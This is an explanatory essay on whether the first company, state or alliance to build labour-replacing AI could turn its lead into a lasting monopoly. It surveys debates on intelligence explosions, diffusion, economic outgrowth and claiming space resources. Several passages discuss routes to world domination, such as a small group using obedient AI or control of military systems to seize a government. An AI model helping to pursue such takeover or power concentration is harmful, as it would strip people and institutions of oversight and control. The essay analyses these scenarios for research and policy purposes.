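# Could the first to build abundance-generating AI keep a monopoly?

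## What the question asks

Abundance-generating AI is artificial intelligence, with robots where needed, that can do nearly all economically useful work, so that output no longer depends on human labour. Nobody has built it yet. Some people who expect it think the first company, state or alliance to build it could turn a head start into lasting economic and political control. Others expect rivals to catch up, as they did with Britain's machinery and later with American semiconductors. Those are the two precedents in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay from the US policy research organisation RAND.

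Control of that kind would be a large change from the present. No country now earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. To produce half the world's output, a country at a quarter would have to double its share, and a company would have to multiply its share more than fifty times. The belief that this could happen matters whether or not it is right, because states that expect an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage may run an all-out race for it, as Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

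Much of the literature uses the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive tasks people can do. Such a system could design a factory without being able to do the physical work of building it. Two works on the economics use the term more broadly and are in effect about abundance-generating AI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, includes physical labour. Sytsma (2026), in RAND's full report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, assumes AI that can replace human labour entirely in production.

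### Models, compute and copying

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train a model by running software that processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs improve. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes data centres that cost billions of dollars. Running the finished model also takes computing power, and the cost grows with use. Compute, the computing power for both training and running models, therefore limits how good a model a developer can train and how many AI workers it can run. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

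Most frontier developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone with enough chips can download and run.

Secrecy slows diffusion, the spread of a technology to others, but there are many ways round it. Staff change jobs, spies and hackers steal secrets, and competitors make the same discovery independently. A rival can also buy access to a model and train its own on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Public announcements can help rivals too. According to Forethought, when OpenAI announced its o1 model, a graph of how performance rose with the compute spent on answering was enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce.

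Diffusion also complicates the meaning of a lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, gives a simple model. Let G be the capability gap, a the follower's own research speed per month, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then advances at a speed of a + δG. If it is keeping pace with the leader, it trails by G/(a + δG) months. If the leader then stops, the follower slows down as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to copy. It therefore needs ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months to catch up, which is longer than the original lag.

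The paper applies this to a scenario with a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months. Diffusion then supplies between 58% and 94% of the follower's progress, with 80% in the middle case. Nobody has measured these numbers directly, but if the 80% figure is about right, stopping all copying would slow the follower to a fifth of its former speed. A follower that stays a steady few months behind can therefore still depend heavily on the leader's leaks.

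### Who could be first, and what they could monopolise

The first mover might be a company, a state or an alliance, and the answer may differ for each. A company can keep to a single strategy more easily than a country can, and Forethought thinks it is more likely to make only the deals that help it pull ahead. But a company owns very little of the world's physical capital, and its government can tax it, break it up or take it over. A state has an army and can ban exports, though its own firms will be competing to sell abroad. An alliance would start with the largest share of the world economy, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, but its members have to stay together.

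These categories can overlap. A government might seize the leading company the week after its breakthrough, and the first mover would then be a state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also distinguishes the group that builds an AI from the group that controls it. Thousands of engineers may work on a system that a handful of people direct. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) includes Bostrom's distinction in a summary of the book's fifth chapter.

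"Monopoly" is also ambiguous. It can mean being the only one with the best AI, owning a dominant share of the world's production, or governing without rivals. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the last of these a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

A company with one kind of monopoly would not necessarily have the others. Grace points out that a company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each of which would use its copies for its own purposes. The company's AI would do most of the world's work and the company would be very rich, but it would have no special say in what the work was for.

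Two terms describe different degrees of dominance. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Sytsma's "decisive economic advantage" exists when economic feedback widens a lead faster than the follower can close it. Sytsma distinguishes this capacity for dominance from any political intention to use it.

### Four steps that can fail separately

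The full claim, that the first mover would end up with lasting economic and political control, requires four things to happen.

1. Someone arrives first by a margin that matters. Someone will be first in the trivial sense, but the margin could be a few days, or automation could come one occupation at a time with no finishing line to cross.
2. The first mover stays ahead. Diffusion works against this. In its favour is the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the improvement of AI software and progress accelerates without more chips.
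3. The first mover turns its lead into a dominant share of output. It could fail here with the best AI in the world, if its customers keep most of the gains or if factories and robots take too long to build.
4. It holds that share against political resistance. Governments can regulate, tax and confiscate, and rival states can threaten force.

In an essay, Forethought outlines how a single company might outgrow the world. The company would automate AI research before anyone else and buy most of the world's compute. Before its monopoly on frontier AI ended, it would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined, while fighting off antitrust cases and government intervention. Forethought considers this plausible but unlikely.

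Splitting the claim into steps matters because their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, would give the whole claim about 6%. At 90% a step, the total is about 66%. So two people can disagree sharply about the conclusion while differing only moderately on each step.

The steps do not have to happen in strict order, however. A leader might lose its technical edge after using it to buy factories, mines and power stations, and a rival that then matched its models would not automatically match its wealth. RAND's essay similarly argues that equal capabilities do not guarantee equal economic outcomes, using the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The third step might also be skipped. 80,000 Hours describes how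 a small group might use AI to seize a government directly, for instance by controlling military systems, without first becoming richer than everyone else. Political control might therefore still be possible even if economic dominance is doubtful.

### Why abundance leaves something to monopolise

Even if AI makes nearly everything cheap to produce, a monopoly on that AI could still be valuable, because a low cost of production does not guarantee a low price. Suppose an AI can draft a contract for one dollar's worth of chips and electricity, and a lawyer charges $500. If several firms sell comparable AI, they undercut one another to win customers, and the price falls towards a dollar. A sole seller faces no such competition and can charge anything up to the cost of the customer's next best option.

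The textbook rule for a sole seller's most profitable price is p = c × ε/(ε − 1), where c is the cost of one more unit and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The price is twice the cost when ε is 2 and five times the cost when ε is 1.25. If c falls a hundredfold and buyers are as sensitive to price as before, the price also falls a hundredfold. Buyers are better off, but the seller still charges the same multiple of cost.

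The quality of the alternative limits that margin. If last year's open-weight model can draft the contract almost as well, the sole owner of the best model can charge only for the difference, so the value of a lead depends heavily on its length. The cost of training also matters because newcomers must meet it before they can compete, which makes it a barrier to entry. If that cost is high enough relative to the market, the result may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several.

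Forethought applies the same reasoning to trade between countries. For example, American AI systems might instruct workers in German factories on how to build robots. If only one company sells AI of that quality, it can charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains. If several compete, the German firms that supply the buildings, machines and workers may keep most of the gains.

Competition can even leave the owners of an abundant good poorer as a group. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, imagine a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each owner gains by digging another well. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, and the benefit goes to everybody who drinks. This requires several owners, because a single owner of every oasis would have stopped digging much earlier. Trammell and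 Patel argue that robots, unlike water, will stay useful as they multiply once human labour no longer holds production back, and that nearly all income will go to their owners.

The other reason is that abundant labour would not make everything else abundant. AI workers need chips, energy, land and raw materials, so having more of them raises demand for those inputs. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income today. Trammell and Patel presume that the share would approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world, though they think it may stay low for a long time. Whoever controlled the scarce inputs could then charge for access to abundance even if the software were free. At present those inputs have many owners in many countries, which makes them hard for a first mover to corner.

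### The debate from 2008 to 2026

The modern argument goes back to a series of blog posts from late 2008 by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and wait until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. His closest real example was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and whose stated aim was to build tools that would help build better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

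Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would be different in kind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes his prediction of a fast, local jump in capability over weeks or hours. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%. In one exchange, which bears on the fourth step, Yudkowsky said the argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

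Yudkowsky imagined a program that a small team might write by hand, while Hanson thought that computer emulations of human brains would probably come first. Frontier AI turned out to need huge data centres, which makes a project harder to keep secret and gives large companies and states a much bigger role.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* popularized the argument in 2014, claiming that a fast enough takeoff could make even a short lead decisive. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the computer scientist Paul Christiano replied that new technologies usually spread and that anyone who expects AI to be an exception has to explain why.

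The economic versions came later. In July 2025, *Against racing to AGI* questioned whether any state could get far enough ahead, given how hard it is to stop other states from stealing a model. In August, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* criticised what it called the "durable lead assumption" in American policy, and Forethought asked whether a country could reach world dominance through growth alone, without attacking anyone. In December, Trammell and Patel shifted the focus from the builders of AI to the owners of capital. In February 2026, Sytsma's report presented a formal model in which an early lead can either fade or reinforce itself, depending on the relative strength of the opposing forces.

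As of December 2026, no company is alone at the frontier of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, which are close in capability. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so the public models are an imperfect guide to the real gaps.

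## The case that the first developer would stay ahead

People who expect the first developer to keep a lasting lead argue that AI progress could become so fast that even a small lead would be enough. They mostly accept that the gaps are small now. In 2026, several companies at the frontier are within months of one another, and none looks able to build a monopoly.

### A short gap and a fast transition

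Bostrom compares the usual gap between rival projects with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the gap is six months and the transition takes ten years, the second project starts the transition when the first is only a twentieth of the way through. If the transition takes a week, the first project finishes long before the second begins. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI system or several would come to dominate, makes a similar comparison for systems that seek power for themselves. According to a reader's 2020 summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a head start of months might be long enough to deal with every potential rival.

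Bostrom thought a fast or medium-speed transition was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary from the same reading group as Grace's, he reasoned that progress depends on how much effort goes into improving the AI and how hard the next improvement is. After a point he calls the crossover, the AI itself supplies much of the effort, so each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next. He also expected improvements to become easier. *Superintelligence 6* calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and disagrees with it.

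Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast as the project. A project could therefore pull far ahead only after the crossover. Christiano expects technology to spread, but he agreed in the same discussion that a very fast change in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

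One estimate in that discussion was that a small project with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Christiano replied that even that increase would give it only a modest fraction of world output.

### The arithmetic of leads

If the follower is on the same path as the leader but T months behind, and ability doubles every d months, the leader's ability is 2^(T/d) times the follower's. With a six-month lag and a six-month doubling time, that factor is 2. If ability doubles every month, the factor is 2⁶, or 64, even though the follower is still six months behind.

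The ratio shrinks when growth slows. Once doublings take six months again, the follower needs six months to bring the ratio back to 2. If progress stops at a ceiling, the follower reaches it six months after the leader. So the leader has to use its advantage to build factories or gain political power while the ratio is still large.

Having 64 times as many AI workers might also give a company a smaller advantage than it sounds, because jobs that have to wait for experiments, deliveries or permits would not get done 64 times as fast.

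### A lead without a sudden jump

Bostrom's argument works best if the transition is very fast. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to do without that assumption. He assumed, as Christiano forecast, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with continuous growth spread over many projects. He still estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

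Kokotajlo claimed that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a modern squadron fighting planes 30 years older would have to worry only about running out of ammunition. If a 30-year lead is decisive at the old pace of technological progress, a three-year lead should be decisive at ten times that pace, and a lead of less than four months at a hundred times. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and his examples are about winning wars, which is different from dominating an economy.

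No great power has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others, so he had to explain how an AI project could gain an equivalent lead. In his toy model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published discoveries, so the project with the biggest private hoard has more to work with than any single rival, even if its rivals together discover far more.

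Leaks and lack of money could both stop the first developer from keeping its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo did not expect either pressure to grow tenfold just because research did. People would still do the leaking and spying, in much the same companies and governments, and the Soviet Union had built its atomic bomb four years after the United States despite having spies in the Manhattan Project. AI companies could run on investors' money for years, as DeepMind was doing with its parent company's. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought secrets leaked much more easily from a whole economy than from one project.

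In the scenario he sketched, the leading companies "go quiet" and the front-runner's lead narrows from a year to six months as secrets get out. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but at 10 to 100 times the old pace, the equivalent is 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times the old pace.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. Similarly, if every project hoards all its ideas, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but not in time.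 If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, its lead in time shrinks dramatically, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars.

If a hypothetical project gains 100 ideas a year, a hoard of 300 is a three-year lead. If general progress then speeds up tenfold, a rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same hoard is a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a hoard of 3,000. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He now thought that for a project that produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

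He did not entirely give up the conclusion. When a commenter suggested that a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas after all, he answered "Maybe". He also thought that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough for such an advantage. A company could reach that share without hiring a large part of the world's scientists if its AI did the research.

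### When AI does the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that had just trained such a system could use the same chips to run a vast number of copies. They expect these copies to be equivalent to millions of top researchers, though the number might start much lower if the first systems had to think for a long time about each problem. In early 2025 they estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and they guessed that the AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. At that pace, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival would have software 8 to 64 times as efficient, instead of twice as efficient.

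Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. In a simple example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows.

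The general rule uses r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the workforce doing it is twice as large, so the time per doubling is multiplied by 2^(1/r)/2. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and at r = 0.8 about 19% more. A software intelligence explosion requires r to be above 1.

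The table applies this rule to two projects that have equal numbers of chips and don't copy each other. The follower automates its research six months after the leader, and each project's first doubling takes one month.

| r | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Leader's ratio at 6 months, when the follower starts | Leader's ratio at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 21 | 5.5 |
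| 1.0 | the same | 64 | 64 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 590 | none: the formula breaks down after about 9 months |

Even at r = 0.8, with no explosion, the leader is briefly 21 times ahead. At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinite progress after about nine months, so something outside the formula must limit progress. Any fixed set of chips has some best possible software, and r falls as research approaches that maximum. The leader's ratio then shrinks, as it does in the first row. The maximum also limits the ratio itself. If the best possible software were 100 times better than the first system to automate research, no lead in software could exceed a factor of 100.

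Eth and Davidson think the ceiling is probably well above that first system. The largest training runs of early 2025 used close to 10²⁶ operations, compared with perhaps 10²⁴ for a human brain in its first thirty years, so training could become about a hundred times more efficient just by matching human learning. Davidson and Houlden's more detailed model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, includes the distance to the ceiling, the initial speed-up from automation, and the diminishing returns to adding more researchers in parallel.

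An r above 1 is not enough to protect the leader, because the follower goes through the same explosion later. In the simple model, a follower with twice as many chips goes through each stage in half the time.

The estimates of r come from the record of human research. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared how fast image recognition became more efficient between 2012 and 2022 with how fast the number of researchers grew. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It got 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. A preliminary analysis of language models suggested a value at least as high as the one for image recognition.

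These figures leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and they do not fully count new abilities. Either omission might mean that the true r is up to twice as high, so Eth and Davidson adjust the figures upwards, to a best guess of between 1 and 4 under recent conditions. The evidence is still indirect. A count of published authors is a crude measure of research effort, and the image-recognition figure measures the cost of training models, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the cost of running models.

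### Whether chips would hold research back

r already accounts for diminishing returns, so they count against an explosion only if they are steep enough to push r below 1. A shortage of computing power for experiments might make them that steep. Researchers test ideas by training models, and all of Epoch's figures come from years in which computing power kept growing. Perhaps the extra chips caused much of the progress that the calculation attributes to the extra people. In that case, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed set of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

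Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If an algorithmic advance let a laptop train a model that once needed a data centre, anybody with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn a lot from small tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With abundant labour, a company could check each experiment for bugs beforehand, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and analyse the results much more thoroughly. It could also put more effort into prompting and the software built around a model, which need relatively little computing power to test.

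These replies do not remove the problem. As models improve, useful experiments may have to grow too, because tests on a very weak model may reveal little about a very strong one. Past researchers could also make the easy discoveries at each new scale of computing, but a fixed set of chips would offer no new scales. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and people do not decide to prevent it. They gave this estimate reluctantly, and because it spans 50%, it gives little reason for confidence either way.

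If experiments turn out to be the main constraint, the leader's position depends much more on how many chips it has. A rival with more chips could run more experiments and might overtake the leader, even with worse AI researchers.

Training time could also slow progress, since a frontier model can take months to train and each generation has to exist before it can help build the next. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the total never exceeds 20 months, however many runs there are. At 75%, it never exceeds eight. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the period between full automation and strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long. A follower six months behind would have much more time to respond to an explosion lasting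 20 months than to one lasting eight.

### How a leader could protect its position

Most of these calculations assume that nobody copies the leader. The leader could try to prevent copying by keeping its best model to itself and selling an older one. If capability doubled every month, a company six months ahead could sell a model that was three months old. Customers would get something eight times as capable as the best rival product, while the company's own researchers used a model eight times as capable as the one it sold. A rival that used distillation would be learning from the older model.

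The discussion of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* gives some commercial reasons to expect a developer to withhold its best models. Cheap models can do much of the work that expensive ones do, and a company may gain less than before from attracting more users. But Kokotajlo's review lists the danger that a project that does not sell its innovations will lose out to others that do and can reinvest the money. Selling an older model reduces that danger, but serving customers still uses chips that could be running AI researchers.

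Automation would also reduce the number of people who know the developer's secrets. If AI systems discovered new training methods and applied them without human help, rivals might have nobody to hire away or recruit as a spy.

They do exist as files, however, and someone who stole the weights would get the whole research workforce at once. If a rival with similar chips needed a month to put a stolen model to work, it would be one month behind instead of six, and with monthly doubling the leader's advantage would fall from a factor of 64 to a factor of 2. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo himself called it "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model. The leader's AI might be better at defending computers than the rival's is at breaking into them, but that would help only if the company secured its systems before the theft.

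The leader could also refuse to help competitors, by denying them access to its models or training those models to turn down requests to reverse-engineer its products. Forethought raises this possibility for American companies whose AI works in foreign factories. Refusing is much less effective when two companies sell AI of similar quality, because a customer turned away by one can go to the other.

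Legitimate copying would continue, since anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. How much this helps a follower depends on how good its AI is. Suppose the leader's technology is advancing 100 times as fast as it used to. Engineers without advanced AI might need a year to understand and reproduce a new machine, and by then the leader would have made a century of progress at the old pace. If they have AI as good as the leader's, their copying should speed up at least as much as the leader's inventing, because a finished machine contains clues that its inventors did not have. A follower six months behind would be between these cases, since its AI would be useful for copying but much weaker than the leader's.

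In the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo agreed that leaks and spying would probably not speed up as much as technology. He was unsure whether this would outweigh the tendency for a lead to shrink as general progress accelerates, but he thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

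## The case that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world

The first country to build abundance-generating AI might lose its technical lead within a few years and still end up dominant, if its economy had by then grown much larger than everyone else's. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, which he calls speculative, Tom Davidson explores whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world this way. The route interests him because the leader would not have to attack anyone or break international norms. He sets aside the chance that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

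### Growth that speeds up with size

When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their sizes stays fixed. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and it still would be in a century if both kept growing at 3% a year.

Davidson expects AGI, which for him includes automated physical labour, to change this. A rich country can use its output to buy more machines, but it cannot manufacture more people to work them. Once AI and robots can do the work, it can spend output on more workers, who produce more output, which pays for more workers. The growth rate then rises as the economy grows. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

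Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table takes k = 0.02 and two economies that start at 1 and 0.8, growing at 2% and 1.6% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
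| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 40 | 5 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 49 | 50 | 3.7 | 93% |

The smaller economy follows the same path 12.5 years later, so here too a fixed lag becomes a huge ratio between their outputs as growth speeds up. The larger economy's output would be infinite in year 50, so the formula must break down before then.

In Davidson's example, one country starts 50% richer than another. At today's growth rate of about 3%, that puts it 14 years ahead. If growth accelerates until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the other country's. The argument therefore depends on output doubling every couple of years at some point. Davidson thinks it could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

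The formula treats each country as if it grew entirely from its own resources. The first objection is that countries trade.

### Why the leader needs more than half

When countries trade, each benefits from the size of the others, so growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while the other countries kept trading with each other, and both sides had the same AI, then under the formula, with k still at 0.02, US output would grow from 1 to only 1.5 over 16 years, while the rest of the world's would grow from 3 to 75. The US share of world output would fall from 25% to 2%.

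Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It could then refuse to trade and still pull ahead, or threaten to do so to get terms that preserve its lead. A country with a quarter of world output cannot make that threat. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, he doubts that such a country could bargain its way up to half, and notes that the United States has not managed this in the past hundred years.

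The United States might outgrow the rest of the world through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total. China, starting at 20%, would reach two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries, most of them before the Industrial Revolution, and by the end other countries still produced 92% of world output.

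An alliance could start with more than half of world GDP. Davidson's approximate shares are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, so losing Australia alone would leave the others with 49%, and they would need a replacement to stay above half.

### Foreign suppliers

The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, require lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an American company trying to replace ASML would have to rediscover much of what it knows.

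Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could withstand the disruption. If it cut off trade and output everywhere fell to a third of its former level, the leader would still have more than half. The loss might also be brief. Recovering from such a fall takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. A gradual separation would be less disruptive, since the leader's growth would slow but its output would not fall.

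This reply works if both sides suffer equally. But the other countries would still trade with one another, and some of them make things the leader cannot. If the leader began with 60% of world output and its output fell to a third of its former level, while the others' output fell only to two thirds, the leader's share would drop to 43% and the others would be on course to outgrow it.

### Copying, and who would stop it

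Davidson finds the spread of technology to other countries the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century because they could adopt technology that already existed. A leader that wanted to outgrow the world would have to prevent other countries from catching up this way, which Davidson thinks would take a large government effort.

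But companies profit from spreading technology. When an American company sells an advanced robot to a German one, both gain, and other German companies may also learn how the robot works. The sale makes the United States richer but reduces its share of future world output. To protect that share, the American government would have to ban the sale or make Germany pay for everything its economy would learn. Davidson thinks such a payment is possible in principle but would take very impressive coordination.

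Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by putting their systems to work abroad. Foreign factories would then build most of the first generation of advanced robots, and those robots would build the next generation in the same places. Foreign governments could tax the robots even if American companies owned them. In the discussion under the essay, Kokotajlo compared this to the factories, mines and railways that European colonisers built on other continents, which did not make the colonies powerful. Davidson found the analogy "chilling".

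He describes two ways a leader might try to outgrow the rest of the world. A small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to run its government and economy, blocking any trade that helped others catch up. Or the United States and its allies could shut out authoritarian countries for security reasons, building on existing export controls on AI chips. He considers the second route more likely. The United States seems much less likely to try to outgrow fellow democracies, since many Americans would object to excluding them and the policy would make Americans poorer too.

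Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying it. He does not know whether it would make that effort, or how hard it would have to try.

### The precedent of exclusion

Members of a winning bloc might also worry that some of them will later outgrow the rest. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who might end up among the 25 has a reason not to join the original bloc.

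Davidson replies that people might take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do, and that AI might help countries make promises they could not break. He puts more weight on two other answers. A bloc united by an ideology such as democracy might trust that no part of it would find an equally strong reason to break away. And if the leader is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from abandoning the other half.

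One commenter questioned whether a government could do that, because its power over the rich comes from the population. If a few people owned the AI while everyone else was poor and no longer needed for work, the owners might choose to share the gains with a much smaller group.

### Making a temporary lead permanent

Faster growth would not keep even a successful leader ahead forever, because followers would catch up once technology reached its limits. The essay's second argument is that the leader could use its temporary advantage to claim resources that nobody owns yet.

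Most of those resources are in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could capture the rest might increase its output about a billionfold, or by 30 doublings, if it had enough raw materials. Suppose a country had 90% of world output when this became possible and claimed 90% of the solar system. Other countries could later match its technology, but they would have only a tenth of the sun's energy. *How to make the future better* warns that a company could also turn a temporary technological advantage into permanent material superiority.

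It is less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get just 60% of the new resources, especially if its rivals understood what was at stake. To get a larger share, it would need some advantage from arriving first. A Forethought podcast suggests several, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from early attempts, and factories in space that avoid the need to launch their products from Earth.

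In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one participant thought the difficulty of sending power and data between planets, and the constant damage from radiation, made permanent dominance by one actor less likely. Another guessed that the Earth still had room for so much growth that one actor might win before anyone industrialised space. Nobody has run an industry in space, so there is little evidence for either view.

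### One company against the world

A company would start with a far smaller share of the world economy than the United States has. Davidson estimates that the world's productive physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, is worth about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. To outgrow the world, a company would need more of this capital than everyone else combined. If it spent $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, it would take four centuries to accumulate $400 trillion worth.

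It would therefore need robots and factories that could build more robots and factories. Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and then has nine months before a rival matches its AI. The table shows how the outcome depends on the doubling time, assuming that the rest of the world stays at $400 trillion.

| Time for capital to double | Company's capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
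|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | just under 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | about 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | about 26 months |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | more than 8½ years |

Only monthly doubling is fast enough. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, so he originally thought the company probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect much faster growth eventually. They describe three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers, and finally nanotechnology takes over. By the end, physical labour might double in days. A company with a nine-month lead would have to get through much of that sequence before its rivals had comparable AI.

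Davidson concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably would not. After a commenter asked why his analysis started at AGI, he added a note saying that he now found this outcome more plausible.

Davidson originally reasoned that people learn to make better robots by making robots. Once the rest of the world also had AGI, it would have more factories than the company, so it would learn faster and pull ahead. But by then the company might have gone through a software intelligence explosion, and its much better AI might learn far more from each robot. Rivals would be on equal terms only after they had gone through the same explosion, so the company would have until then to overtake the rest of the world in physical capital. Davidson therefore decided to count that time from the end of the company's explosion. This helps the company because it would have better AI and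 more time to experiment with robots before it needed them to double every month.

He then sketched the version he thought might be most plausible, in which the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and a doubling time that starts at a month and gets shorter. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would have only $16 trillion after six months, or 4% of the $400 trillion everyone else had. But if it halved with every three doublings, as the commenter had suggested, the company would pass everyone else in about four months. Nobody has observed anything like either growth rate in an economy. Davidson said he would still bet against the company.

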